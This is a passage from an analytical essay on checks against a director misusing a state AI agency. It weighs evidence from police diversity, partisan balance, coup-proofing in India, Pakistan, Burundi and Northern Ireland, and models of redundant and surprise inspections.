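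Chicago's experience is discouraging about refusal and reporting. In 2014, in the middle of the period that Ba and colleagues studied, a police officer killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald. After an attempted cover-up, critics condemned the department for its "code of silence". About half of its officers were minorities at the time. Many of them were apparently willing to make fewer petty arrests, but the department still didn't have a reputation for reporting misconduct by its officers.

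The patrol records also illustrate the key-team problem. In roughly 40% of patrol assignments, every officer came from the same demographic group, so the researchers could make no comparison. These were typically smaller tasks with fewer officers. Even a thoroughly mixed organisation can have many uniform teams without anyone intending to create them.

Ba and colleagues caution against reading their results as a forecast of what new hiring would achieve, because future recruits may differ from current officers and commanders would deploy them differently. Black officers may stop fewer people because they are less biased or because they respond more leniently to the same offence, and the records can't show which. In Science News' *Black, Hispanic and female police use force less often than white male*, Engel adds that officers may respond differently to training, or civilians may respond differently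 to officers, and that researchers need to test other cities. The cause matters a great deal for an operating agency, because staff who treated everyone's access requests more leniently would make abuse easier.

### When the organisation's culture prevails

Wilkins and Williams (2008), however, found more racial profiling in police divisions with more Black officers, though they had expected less. Adler, a human resources director in Maryland who criticised the work, gives the details of their paper, *Black or blue*, in *Public Administration Research*. Wilkins and Williams analysed 168,901 traffic stops in San Diego in 2000 and compared Black drivers' share of the stops with their share of the eligible driving population. A 1% increase in Black officers was associated with a 1.98% increase in the number of Black drivers stopped. A year later they reported a similar result, a 0.98% increase,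 for Latino officers and drivers.

Their explanation is socialisation, the process by which training and daily work teach recruits to think like the organisation. On this account, minority officers face so much pressure to fit in that being police comes to matter more than being Black or Latino. Adler objects that division totals can't show what any individual officer did, so ambitious officers from the majority might have made the extra stops. The interviews behind the socialisation explanation were also with officers from outside San Diego.

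The Chicago study is another reason to trust the San Diego figures less, though it doesn't show that socialisation is weak. When Ba and colleagues reran their analysis with the coarser data that earlier researchers had used, the estimates changed a great deal and sometimes reversed. If San Diego's commanders sent Black officers to the most heavily policed areas, as Chicago's did, the totals could look as they do even if no officer had adopted a "blue" mentality.

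A broader study, *Minority representation in policing and racial profiling* (Shjarback, Decker and colleagues, 2017), examined more than 150 police agencies in Illinois and Missouri. Forces that better matched their populations did not have smaller racial disparities in traffic stops, and the make-up of the town was a better predictor. This study also compares totals, so its result and the findings about individual officers could both be true. Black officers may make gentler decisions shift by shift while the force's overall record hardly changes, because commanders still decide where to patrol and what to reward. For an agency that could be used to take power, the overall record matters most, because even if half the staff ran fewer improper searches, the rest could still run enough to find what the director wanted.

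Socialisation is also likely to be strong in such an agency. Security vetting selects people who will keep secrets, and years of classified work leave them with few colleagues outside the building. Suppose this raised each B's probability of complying in the invented team from 0.60 to 0.90. The evenly mixed team would still meet the quota, but it would comply with probability 0.53, not far below the uniform team's 0.66.

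### Does a mixed group question itself more?

So far the benefit of a mixed team has depended on what the members of B do, but they might also change how everyone else behaves. *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014) tested this with experimental stock markets. In a price bubble, traders collectively pay far more for an asset than it is worth, which makes bubbles a convenient case of people making the same mistake together.

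The researchers put 180 people into 30 markets of six traders, in Southeast Asia and North America. They randomly assigned people either to a market where everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group or to one with at least one member of a minority. The six traders in each market saw one another in a waiting room and then went to separate cubicles. All had the information needed to work out what the stocks were worth. They traded for real money over ten rounds and could see every bid and sale, but not who had made it.

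Prices matched true values 58% better in the mixed markets than in the uniform ones. Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept inflated offers, and their bubbles burst more severely. The researchers tested how well each person could price stocks before trading began, and found the two kinds of market about equally accurate. Trading then made prices more accurate in the mixed markets and less accurate in the uniform ones.

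Levine and colleagues think that people put too much confidence in the judgement of others from their own ethnic group and scrutinise it less. On their account, minority traders didn't need to contribute special knowledge, because their presence made everybody more careful. If something like this happened in a key team, a refusal would become more likely. Suppose adding one B to seven A's lowered each A's chance of complying from 0.95 to 0.90. The chance that nobody refuses would be 0.29, instead of 0.42 if the A's were unaffected.

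Suppose the director's order arrives with a memo from the legal office, and the first two administrators sign. The third might be a little more inclined to read the memo himself in a demographically mixed team than in a uniform one, where he may assume that the first two checked it.

Correlated error is what one would want to reduce in a key team, but the evidence on it is weaker than the headline result. The direct measure, which filters out individual mistakes to leave the ones that traders had in common, differed between the two kinds of market only at P < 0.068, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. This may be because there were few markets.

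Varma (2014), in *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, also objects that the experiment had no markets made up entirely of minority traders, so it couldn't separate the effect of a mixture from the effect of having minority traders present. Minority traders who had trained in business or finance might have been unusually able. He points out that even the uniform markets in Southeast Asia priced more accurately than the mixed ones in North America, which suggests large differences between groups of participants. The test before trading partly answers this criticism, since it found no advantage for the mixed markets, but it can't rule out that minority traders had a skill that only showed during trading.

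Experiments of this type have also replicated poorly. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate 17 results from four prominent studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Of the 14 results originally reported as statistically significant, three replicated. The average effect was 2.9% of the original size. The findings they name concern emotions, self-control, gender, experience and cognitive skill, and there appears to be no direct replication of the result on ethnicity. A large effect from 30 small markets in this field deserves a fair amount of doubt.

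Even if the effect is real, a trader who rejects an inflated offer protects her own money and offends nobody, since she doesn't know who made it, while an administrator who questions an order knows whom she is offending. The anonymity may also explain why one minority trader could be enough in the experiment, when Meier's idea of critical mass suggests that one is often too few. Nobody could pressure the lone trader to conform, whereas a minority official in an agency works face to face with the colleagues her presence is supposed to make more careful.

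### What balancing by party adds

The United States has long balanced the leadership of many civilian agencies by party instead of ethnicity. More than half of federal agencies with multimember boards have such a rule, which usually limits any one party to a bare majority of members. Critics long suspected that presidents satisfied it by appointing allies who belonged to the other party in name only. A 1976 report for a Senate committee criticized presidents of both parties for avoiding "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party.

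In *Partisan Balance With Bite*, Feinstein and Hemel (2018) compared the ideology of 578 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014 with that of the appointing president, using each appointee's own campaign donations to estimate their ideology. Over the whole period, appointees from the other party differed from both the president and appointees from the president's own party. But the difference was modest until the early 1990s. Jimmy Carter often chose moderate Republicans, while Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush often chose centrist or conservative Democrats. From the mid-1990s onwards, Republicans appointed by Democrats tended to be quite conservative, and Democrats appointed by George W. Bush tended to be quite liberal.

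Feinstein and Hemel's results fit better with a shortage of suitable candidates than with pressure from the Senate. As the parties sorted by ideology, liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became rare, and a president who wanted a like-minded member of the other party had trouble finding a qualified one. Feinstein and Hemel found no sign that presidents chose more genuine opponents when the other party controlled the Senate, as one would expect if senators were forcing them to. The wording of the rule can't explain the change either.

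As with the invented key team, the rule began to constrain presidents once the label predicted what people believed. This also suggests that a small recruitment pool, which makes balancing so difficult in a technical agency, makes the rule harder to cheat. Suppose one B in ten is secretly devoted to the director, who needs four such people. The director would almost certainly find four among 100 qualified B's, but the chance of finding four among 12 is about 3%.

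Feinstein and Hemel measured who got appointed, and they say that this doesn't establish how agencies behave as a result. They cite Daniel Ho's unpublished 2007 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms. Ho found that commissioners' party strongly predicted their votes, even when he held constant the party of the appointing president. That is active representation of a party, and a clearer case than most of the police studies provide, though voting against colleagues is a normal part of a commissioner's job and carries little risk.

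A bare majority can still outvote everyone else. Under the invented compliance rates, an improper order passes with probability 0.97 if three A's and two B's decide by majority, and 0.31 if all five must agree. An agency that copied the usual American arrangement would get two members who could not veto an order but could object and inform legislators, which is how one account in Feinstein and Hemel's article explains the value of these rules. Another is that the rules obstruct presidents by making them rely on political enemies, and requiring unanimity would make that complaint much stronger.

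Investors seem to value partisan balance in some settings. Delaware's constitution lets no party hold more than a bare majority of judges on the state's courts. A federal court ruled against this limit in December 2017, and the Supreme Court restored it three years later. Feinstein and Hemel (2025), in *The Market Value of Partisan Balance*, found that shares in Delaware companies did unusually badly on the day of the first ruling and unusually well on the day of the second. The reaction came mainly from small and medium-sized firms, with no discernible reaction among the largest. Investors may be right that balanced courts decide cases better, but their trades reflect what they expect from commercial judges, who work largely in public, whereas an agency's administrators would not.

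### Which trait would predict refusal?

None of these researchers observed anyone receiving an unlawful order, so their evidence doesn't show which traits best predict refusal. But Black officers in Chicago differed most from white officers when the civilian was Black, and party predicted votes at a commission where the parties disagree about policy. These findings hint that a trait is most likely to matter when it connects the official to the person the decision would hurt. If so, party would matter most when a director orders staff to spy on opposition candidates, and region when a director orders them to suspend a regional government's accounts.

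A fixed rule for balancing staff would have to anticipate which group a director would target. A director bound by a regional quota could still use the models against judges or journalists, who come from every region. Balancing by party would require somebody to record the political affiliation of administrators whom the public expects to be neutral, and a director could use that list to choose whom to remove. People could also switch parties to get a good job, whereas they can't change where they were born.

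Gender balance is easier to administer, and Chicago's female officers used less force than men within every racial group. But this doesn't show that they would disobey orders, and the difference in arrests was much smaller. Findings about gender also don't always replicate. Eckel and Füllbrunn (2015) reported in *Thar SHE Blows?* that experimental markets with more women had smaller bubbles, but this was one of the results Huber and colleagues failed to reproduce.

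Dependence on the director might predict compliance better than any demographic trait. An administrator who got her last two promotions from the director and has little chance of finding similar work elsewhere has more to lose by refusing an order than one on loan from a university, whatever groups the two belong to. This is a conjecture, but a rule could reduce dependence directly, for example by having a court or the legislature appoint half of the key team. The director would also find it harder to fill those positions with loyalists than under a demographic rule, because she wouldn't make the appointments.

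Balancing several traits at once would cover more targets but would make each vacancy very hard to fill. A key team of eight has room for exactly one person from each combination of two regions, two parties and two sexes. If one member resigned, the agency might have to find a woman from the north who supports the opposition, holds the right clearance and knows how to run a supercomputer.

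## What happened when states mixed their forces and set them to check one another?

Armies provide the closest large body of evidence on whether such rules restrain people who could take over a state. A small group of officers can use weapons that civilians lack against the government. Rulers have long tried to prevent this by mixing demographic groups in one force, or by counterbalancing the army with presidential guards, militias or armed police under separate command. Police forces are less likely to seize power, but Northern Ireland's is also a useful case because it worked under a strict hiring quota for ten years.

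Leaders of an operating agency, like those of an army, need other people's cooperation to misuse what they control, but the agency's misuse would be harder to see. The political scientist Erica De Bruin defines a coup attempt as "illegal and overt actions intended to seize executive authority", as quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. Rival forces that see tanks outside a broadcasting station know there is something to resist, but they would get no such signal if a director used AI models to analyze opposition candidates' messages.

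Counterbalancing also differs from review because a rival force can block a road or open fire, while an inspector usually writes a report. The closest AI equivalent of counterbalancing would be a second agency with its own computing centre, or a reviewing agency that could revoke the first agency's credentials.

Researchers who study coups mostly ask whether the ruler survives, so by their standard counterbalancing has worked if a dictator's guards defeat a mutinous army. But in the spying example, the head of government may be the person who wants the candidates' messages, and counterbalancing may do nothing to protect the public from a ruler.

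### India and Pakistan

In 1947 India and Pakistan divided a single colonial army between them. Pakistan had coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999, as LSE's review of Steven Wilkinson's book *Army and Nation* (2015) notes, and India has had none. Yet many people at independence saw India's army as a threat to democracy because it recruited explicitly by caste and religion, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Military and Indian Democracy Since Independence* (2015).

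Differences in training don't explain much. Swarajya's *Our Army and Democracy* describes Indian and Pakistani commanders who had been classmates at Sandhurst, the British officers' academy, and who differed little in political outlook. In 1963 two American scholars asked the Indian general J. N. Chaudhuri, who was himself in a position to attempt a coup, about the one his classmate Ayub Khan had carried out in 1958. Chaudhuri was rather understanding, and supposed that Ayub had found Pakistan's president "playing ducks and drakes" with the political situation.

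Wilkinson, a political scientist at Yale, gives three reasons for the difference. Pakistan began with worse social, strategic and military conditions, India's Congress party was a much stronger institution, and Jawaharlal Nehru's government took deliberate steps to check the army. The first reason includes the make-up of the two armies. Bommakanti (2018), reviewing the book, explains that Pakistan combined British India's most overrepresented recruiting regions, West Punjab and the North-West Frontier, with populous East Bengal, the most underrepresented. Shukla (2015), in *That meddlesome Punjabi army*, reports that Wilkinson thinks the resulting Punjabi majority largely explains why Pakistan's army intervenes in politics.

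India mixed its forces and set them to check one another. Its leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief, which left the heads of the army, navy and air force as equals under a civilian minister. They kept the chiefs' terms short and chose senior officers from a range of regions. They also built up large paramilitary forces under the home ministry, so the army was never the only armed body in the country.

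India mixed its rank and file much less than its top ranks. According to Bommakanti, Wilkinson's core claim is that people wrongly think the Indian army represents Indian society. Recruiters still favour the "martial" groups that the British considered natural soldiers. In 1949 politicians were led to expect new units open to all Indians, but according to Swarajya, the army later expanded its existing corps instead. Many infantry regiments still recruit from one group or a few.

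In 1984, group loyalty led some soldiers in such an army to mutiny, but it didn't stop the operation that provoked them. In June the government sent troops into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, to remove armed militants. Sikh soldiers in several places mutinied when they heard about it. The attack was on something sacred to their own group, which fits the idea that a trait predicts refusal best when it connects the official to the people harmed. But the mutinies came after the operation, and Major General Kuldip Singh Brar, who commanded the assault, was also a Sikh.

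The effects of India's two safeguards are hard to separate because the same leaders adopted them at about the same time. Bommakanti describes a more diverse force "coupled with coup-proofing measures", and a comparison of two countries can't show which safeguard mattered. However, the ranks stayed uneven while the command structure changed, and there was still no coup. This suggests that dividing command and mixing senior officers did more than mixed recruitment, as one would expect if only the key team's make-up matters. The evidence is weak, since a strong governing party might have kept the generals out of politics without either safeguard. LSE's review also credits India's federal institutions.

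Pakistan's coup leaders complicate the ethnic explanation. Of the three generals who took power in the coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999, only Zia-ul-Haq, in 1977, was Punjabi. Ayub Khan came from the North-West Frontier, and Pervez Musharraf from an Urdu-speaking family that had moved from Delhi. A largely Punjabi army followed all three. If its narrow recruitment made coups easier, this was probably more because soldiers felt close to one another and distant from the rest of the country than because they wanted a fellow Punjabi in office. A key team drawn from one group might likewise obey a director from another, so checking that the director and the administrators had different backgrounds wouldn't be enough.

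### Armies filled with the ruler's own group

In *The ethnic army and the state*, Kristen Harkness (2016) studies what happens when rulers do the opposite of balancing. She points out that earlier comparisons between countries found little consistent evidence that ethnicity affects coups. Her explanation concerns what rulers do to an army's ethnic make-up, since a country can be very diverse without its president trying to push half the officers out.

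For *Statistical Tests*, a chapter of her book, Harkness (2018) compiled data on African armies from archives in Africa, Europe and the United States. Countries whose rulers built ethnic armies (forces stacked with their own group) when the officer corps was already diverse had nearly four times as many coup attempts as countries where this didn't happen. This is probably because officers who expect to lose their careers, and perhaps their lives, have a motive to attempt a coup and still command troops for a while.

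This large difference supports balancing in one respect. A leader who inherits a mixed force can't quietly turn it into a loyal one, because the people being replaced may fight back. In an operating agency, administrators who saw the director replacing them one by one could go to a court or a newspaper, which would be much better than a coup. But they would still have their credentials, so they could also lock everyone else out of the models or copy the models before leaving.

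Harkness also finds that governments became less stable when they dismantled ethnic armies during the later period of democratisation. Soldiers who owed their positions to the old arrangement now stood to lose them. A country that let an operating agency become demographically uniform and decided to balance it five years later would face a milder form of this problem. Applying a balancing rule from the day the agency opened would be much easier, because nobody would yet hold a post that the rule would take away.

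Rulers still stack their armies despite these dangers, and Roessler (2011) explains why in *The Enemy Within*. He argues that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude other ethnic groups, even at the risk of civil war, because of a commitment problem, in which neither side can make a promise that the other has reason to believe.

Suppose a president and a powerful ally from another group share control of the army. Either could use his soldiers to remove the other. Both may prefer to keep sharing power, but each knows that whoever strikes first will probably win. So the president moves a few loyal units closer to the capital as a precaution. The ally takes this for a plot and does the same, which confirms the president's fears. Eventually the president expels the ally's group from the government. Its members can no longer stage a coup from within, but they can start a rebellion.

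Roessler (2016) develops this into a "coup–civil war trap", in which a ruler can reduce one danger only by increasing the other. Harkness's results seem to conflict with this, because stacking in her data comes with more coup attempts. Both could be right if the two dangers arise at different times. Officers who are being pushed out may attempt a coup while they still have troops, but once they have gone, they are more of a rebellion risk than a coup risk.

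Roessler's argument is a serious objection to demographic balancing, because bringing a rival group into an agency also gives that group the means to seize it. If two factions each have administrators who can run the models without the other's consent, each has a reason to seize the agency before the other does, and there are two possible usurpers instead of one. Requiring one administrator from each group to approve any sensitive operation would remove most of this danger, because neither faction could carry out such an operation alone, but it would also let either faction block lawful work.

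His argument also depends on weak institutions. *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, a scholarly review of his book, attributes the problem to informal power-sharing, where agreements between strongmen replace enforceable rules. A country with independent courts and technical controls on access might escape the trap, but an agency that could read judges' messages would weaken those courts.

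### Burundi's half-and-half army

Burundi had much of this history before it tried a formal rule. After a failed coup by Hutu officers in 1965, the authorities purged Hutus, who are about 85% of the population, from the army until Tutsis, who are about 14%, dominated it. The army took part in mass killings of Hutus in 1972. In 1993 soldiers murdered the country's first elected Hutu president, and a civil war followed.

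Burundi's Arusha peace agreement of 2000 and its constitution of 2005 provided that no ethnic group could make up more than half of the defence and security forces. In practice, the army was divided about equally between Hutus and Tutsis, and Tutsis were roughly six times as likely as Hutus to serve. The rule's purpose was to prevent either group from using the army against the other, which is much closer to what an operating agency would need than an army that resembles the population.

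In *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?* (2013), Cyrus Samii studied how serving in the mixed army affected soldiers. He compared soldiers slightly below the compulsory retirement age for their rank, who stayed on and served alongside former enemies, with soldiers slightly above it, who had to leave. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so any later difference between them probably comes from service in the mixed army. Comparing everyone who served with everyone who left could have been misleading, since the more tolerant soldiers may have chosen to stay.

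Samii found that soldiers who served in the mixed army behaved with less prejudice toward the other group, and the experience didn't seem to make ethnicity more important to them. The army as a whole had also integrated further and more smoothly than one would expect given its violent history. The retirement rule makes this better evidence of cause and effect than comparisons between countries. But the evidence is mainly about soldiers close to retirement age, and Samii measured prejudice, not willingness to disobey.

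Less prejudice is welcome in itself, but it could make balancing less useful as a safeguard. If years of shared service teach Hutu and Tutsi officers to trust one another, they may stop giving each other the extra scrutiny that Levine and colleagues credited for the accuracy of their mixed markets. A balanced agency whose staff get along might become as cohesive as one drawn from a single group, and so a weaker check on its director.

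The army faced a harder test in 2015, when President Pierre Nkurunziza sought a third term that his opponents considered unconstitutional. On 13 May General Godefroid Niyombare announced that he had removed the president, who was abroad. Loyal soldiers held the state broadcaster, and the coup collapsed within two days.

The army didn't divide along ethnic lines. Niyombare was a Hutu who had fought in the same rebel movement as the president, and another of the coup's leaders was a Tutsi former defence minister. World Politics Review's *Burundi's Military Still Key to Stability Amid Political Crisis* (2015), written a month later, calls the army's ethnic balance one of the peace agreement's most successful results and credits power-sharing with helping to keep the country relatively stable. That is plausible, since a Tutsi-dominated army facing a Hutu president might have restarted the civil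 war.

The mixed army was much less effective at restraining the president, who won his third term. The police, the intelligence service and the ruling party's youth wing, the Imbonerakure, carried out much of the repression that followed, so he could work around army units he didn't trust. UN investigators and human rights groups reported arrests, disappearances and killings of soldiers from the old Tutsi-dominated army, and other soldiers fled. The ethnic cap left the president free to replace independent Tutsi officers with compliant ones.

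Burundi's 2018 constitution kept the 50% cap for the army and police but appears to exempt the intelligence service. It also provides for the Senate to assess whether ethnic quotas in the government, parliament and courts should continue, and the Senate began that assessment in 2023. The apparent exemption for the intelligence service is the most relevant to an agency that runs AI infrastructure, because a surveillance body is the part of the state that most resembles such an agency.

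Sustainable Security's *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* considers several cases from other countries over four decades in which former enemies joined one army after a civil war, and finds little evidence that this made peace last longer. The effect of integration is hard to isolate because the warring sides usually agree to it as part of a wider settlement. The other terms may be the reason a settlement holds, and a settlement may fail for reasons that even a well-mixed army could not have overcome.

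### Police recruitment in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland used a slower method, recruitment, to balance its police. Catholics made up over 40% of the population in 2001 but only about 8% of police officers. After the 1998 peace agreement, a commission led by Chris Patten recommended that half of all new recruits come from a Catholic background. The reformed force, the Police Service of Northern Ireland, applied this rule from 2001 until March 2011. It appointed equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics from a pool of all candidates who met the required standard.

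By the end, Catholics made up about 30% of officers. If recruits replace a fraction *r* of a force that is 8% Catholic, and half the recruits are Catholic, the new share is 0.08(1 − *r*) + 0.5*r*. This reaches 30% when *r* is about 0.52, so roughly half the force had to be new. Generous severance payments for older officers made that turnover possible within a decade. An operating agency that applied a quota only to new staff could wait at least as long for a similar change, and probably longer in its key posts, which tend to go to experienced people.

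Growth in the Catholic share of officers nearly stopped when the rule ended. Catholics are now about a third of officers, only a few percentage points more than in 2011, while people from a Catholic background are about 46% of the population. This is partly because fewer Catholics apply, and those who join may face disapproval or violence from their own community. In April 2011, days after the quota lapsed, dissident republicans killed Ronan Kerr, a 25-year-old Catholic constable. Groups that distrust an operating agency might also pressure their members not to work there, and those who joined anyway might have fewer ties to the group they were supposed to protect.

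Catholic confidence in the police rose over the quota years, but the new recruits may not have caused the rise. The force also got a new name and badge, an independent ombudsman to investigate complaints, and a Policing Board that included politicians from several parties. Sinn Féin, the largest Irish republican party, began to support the police in 2007. Any of these changes could have raised trust, and the end of most political violence probably helped more than all of them.

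There is less evidence on conduct. No study appears to have compared Catholic and Protestant officers shift by shift, as Ba and colleagues compared Black and white officers in Chicago. One later case is discouraging and unusually close to the spying example. In 2018 the police arrested two journalists, Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey, over a documentary about the murder of six Catholic men in a pub in 1994 and the police investigation of it. The chief constable then authorised covert surveillance to identify their source. In December 2024 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance in the United Kingdom, ruled that he had acted unlawfully.

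By 2018 nearly a third of the force was Catholic, and the subject of the film mattered a great deal to many Catholics. The case shows that a police force can become much more representative and still carry out an improper operation against journalists. But the key team for this kind of surveillance is small, and the case doesn't show that Catholic officers approved of the operation or even knew about it.

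### Rival forces

Counterbalancing gives another organisation a reason to stop the people involved, so it doesn't depend on their conscience. De Bruin has done the most detailed work on it. She collected data on countries' security forces over several decades and combined them with case studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed when a ruler has counterbalanced the army with other armed forces. This could be because plotters find it harder to coordinate, since the commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would arouse suspicion if they did. It could also be because the other forces resist, expecting to lose their status or be disbanded if the plotters win. The case studies support the second explanation more strongly, in which a presidential guard, for example, fights partly because a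 new president wouldn't need it.

Inspectors at a reviewing agency have little personal reason to stop a director from taking power if they would keep their jobs and budgets afterward. They may resist out of principle, but De Bruin's cases suggest that self-interest is a more dependable motive. A reviewing agency would probably be a stronger check if its staff answered to the legislature or courts that the director would need to sideline.

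Counterbalancing doesn't seem to discourage coup attempts. De Bruin finds that the risk of an attempt is higher in the year after a state creates a new force. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she explains that counterbalancing can provoke new plots by causing resentment in the army, even as it makes those plots harder to carry out.

Whether the ruler is safer overall depends on how the two effects compare. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new force cuts this rate from 50% to 30% but attempts become two-thirds more common. Successful coups would then be as frequent as before, and failed ones would be more frequent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that the ruler is safer.

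PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, published a review of De Bruin's book by a scholar whose own research had left him "unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups". He considers that view consistent with her findings. He also asks whether her result on coup success would hold if counterbalancing were measured differently, a fair question, since researchers could reasonably disagree about which bodies can resist an army.

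The type of force seems to matter. De Bruin finds that new popular militias and intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but she finds no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and were not overthrown, and Modibo Keïta fell after building a popular militia in Mali. But Kwame Nkrumah's new force in Ghana was a presidential guard, and the army overthrew him in 1966.

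Soldiers may resent a new force most when it competes for their central job. A militia offers another way to defend the country, and an intelligence service may spy on the officers, whereas police mostly do work that armies are willing to leave to others. This is speculative, but it suggests that an operating agency would resist a rival computing centre more strongly than a reviewing agency that did not seek to run models. However, a reviewing agency with deep access to logs would somewhat resemble the new intelligence services, which were among the forces associated with more coup attempts.

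The most serious risk of counterbalancing is escalation. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but are more likely to when an armed counterweight exists. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. The armed resistance that defeats coups also makes them bloodier, because an army that meets no resistance can take power without killing anyone. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she adds that counterbalancing can reduce an army's effectiveness and create incentives to repress civilians.

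### Did fear of coups come first?

Rulers don't adopt these measures at random, so an existing danger might explain both a new force and a coup attempt. A president who hears rumours of a plot, for example, is more likely to create a new guard and also more likely to face an attempt, even if the guard makes no difference. De Bruin thinks that new forces provoke attempts, but The Strategy Bridge reports that she acknowledges she can't show this with her data.

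A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose 100 insecure rulers each face a 10% annual risk of a coup attempt, and 100 secure rulers each face a 2% risk. If 80 of the insecure rulers and 20 of the secure ones create a new force that has no effect on the risk, the rulers with new forces will still average an 8.4% risk, compared with 3.6% for the others. A researcher who couldn't tell secure rulers from insecure ones would conclude that new forces more than double the risk.

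The same problem affects Harkness's fourfold difference, since rulers who already feared their officers had the strongest reason to replace them with members of their own group. This could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because in her account the excluded officers had a clear motive to act. In Burundi and Northern Ireland the bias probably runs the other way. Both adopted balancing as part of a peace settlement, when violence was likely to fall anyway, so mixed forces may appear more effective than they were.

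De Bruin's finding that coups fail more often against rulers who counterbalance is harder to dismiss in this way. If insecure rulers are the ones who counterbalance, one might expect coups against them to succeed more often, since they have more enemies. The failures may instead come from resentful soldiers launching desperate attempts with poor odds. But in her case studies other forces resisted the plotters, so counterbalancing probably accounts for part of the effect.

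Her research doesn't test whether a counterweight should itself be demographically mixed. Rulers often recruit presidential guards from their own group, so the same force can involve both stacking and counterbalancing. Such a guard may protect the ruler well from the army and still be the first unit he sends against the opposition. Similarly, a president who set up a second AI agency under a cousin would have counterbalanced the first, but opposition candidates would then have reason to fear both.

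Two rival AI agencies could also escalate a dispute. If each controlled powerful models and the country disagreed about who was lawfully in charge, each might attack the other's systems and disrupt the hospitals and power grids that depended on them. A reviewing agency that could only revoke credentials or cut the electricity to a computing centre would carry less of this risk, because it would have no models of its own to fight with. However, it would need people willing to use these controls, and it would have to learn of the abuse while the controls still worked.

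## When does repeated review by several agencies catch abuse?

A reviewing agency can learn of an abuse by looking for it or by waiting for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the first method "police patrols" and the second "fire alarms". They argued that the US Congress relies on procedures that let affected people and interest groups object to an agency's actions, and steps in when they do. This takes less work than watching every agency all year, so legislators who seem idle may still have some control.

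Legislators also have political reasons to prefer alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who observed that routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes, while answering an alarm makes headlines. But an alarm works only if a legislator responds, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that researchers know far less about when individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that let them. Scholars also disagree about how well oversight works in general. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that it has a significant effect on agencies, even though Congress is badly designed to provide oversight.

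Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody notices the abuse. In the spying example, a regional government would know within minutes that it had lost its accounts and could go to court the same day, but the opposition candidates would have no idea that anyone was reading their messages. Only the agency's own staff could report the spying. The two safeguards might support each other here, because an administrator from a mixed key team who didn't dare refuse the order might still report it if an outside body existed to receive the report and protect her. If nobody on the team reported it, only an inspection would reveal the spying.

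### How much do extra reviews add?

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlapping agencies in 1969, when reformers usually treated duplication as waste. He borrowed the engineering idea that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts fail independently and the system needs only one of them to work.

If each review detects an abuse with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* reviews miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, a single review will probably miss the abuse, but the chance that at least one review detects it is 0.66 with three reviews and 0.99 with twelve. On these assumptions, a country can detect abuse reliably with mediocre inspectors if it has enough of them.

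A shared blind spot limits how much abuse repeated review can catch. Suppose one abuse in five is invisible to every reviewer, and each review detects any other abuse with probability 0.375. The average detection rate per review is still 0.3, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, but the chance of detection after *n* reviews is now 0.8 × (1 − 0.625ⁿ), which stays below 0.8 however many reviews there are.

| Number of reviews | Chance of detection if reviews are independent | Chance if one abuse in five is a shared blind spot |
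|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The values in the last column never exceed 0.80, however many reviews there are. The first row shows a problem for anyone designing such a system, because a single round of reviews would look the same in both cases. A legislature therefore could not tell from its inspectors' average success rate alone whether hiring more of them was worthwhile.

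Changing how one reviewer works can do more than adding reviewers. Suppose one of the twelve reviewers switches from the agency's logs to a separate source, which gives it a 0.3 chance of detecting any given abuse, including abuse the others can't see. The overall chance of detection rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If three of the twelve do this independently, it rises to 0.93.

These figures are based on a blind spot that covers a fixed share of abuses, so they are likely to overstate how well review works. A director who learns what the inspectors read will move the spying somewhere else. After a few review cycles, the blind spot might cover most of the serious abuses, even if the inspectors still caught a fair share of the careless ones.

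### Abuses that fit between reviews

An abuse may also end before inspectors arrive. If they check what the systems are doing on one day in every 60, an abuse that starts at a random time and lasts 10 days has a 1/6 chance of overlapping an inspection. If they then have a 0.3 chance of detecting it, the overall chance of catching it is 0.05.

A director who knows the inspection schedule can begin the abuse the morning after one inspection and finish seven weeks before the next, so the chance of catching it falls to zero. Unannounced visits prevent this. If they come at random, averaging one every 60 days, the probability that at least one falls within a given 10-day period is 1 − e^(−1/6), or about 0.15. That is slightly lower than the fixed schedule's chance of catching abuse that starts at a random time, because random visits sometimes bunch together. For a six-week operation before an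 election, the chance of at least one visit would be about 0.50.

Surprise inspections also have a weakness, because nobody can tell whether a five-month gap between visits is random or means the inspectors have stopped coming. With a fixed review cycle, legislators know when a report is due and can ask for it if it doesn't arrive. An operating agency could be subject to both, with a compulsory full review on a published date and random visits in between.

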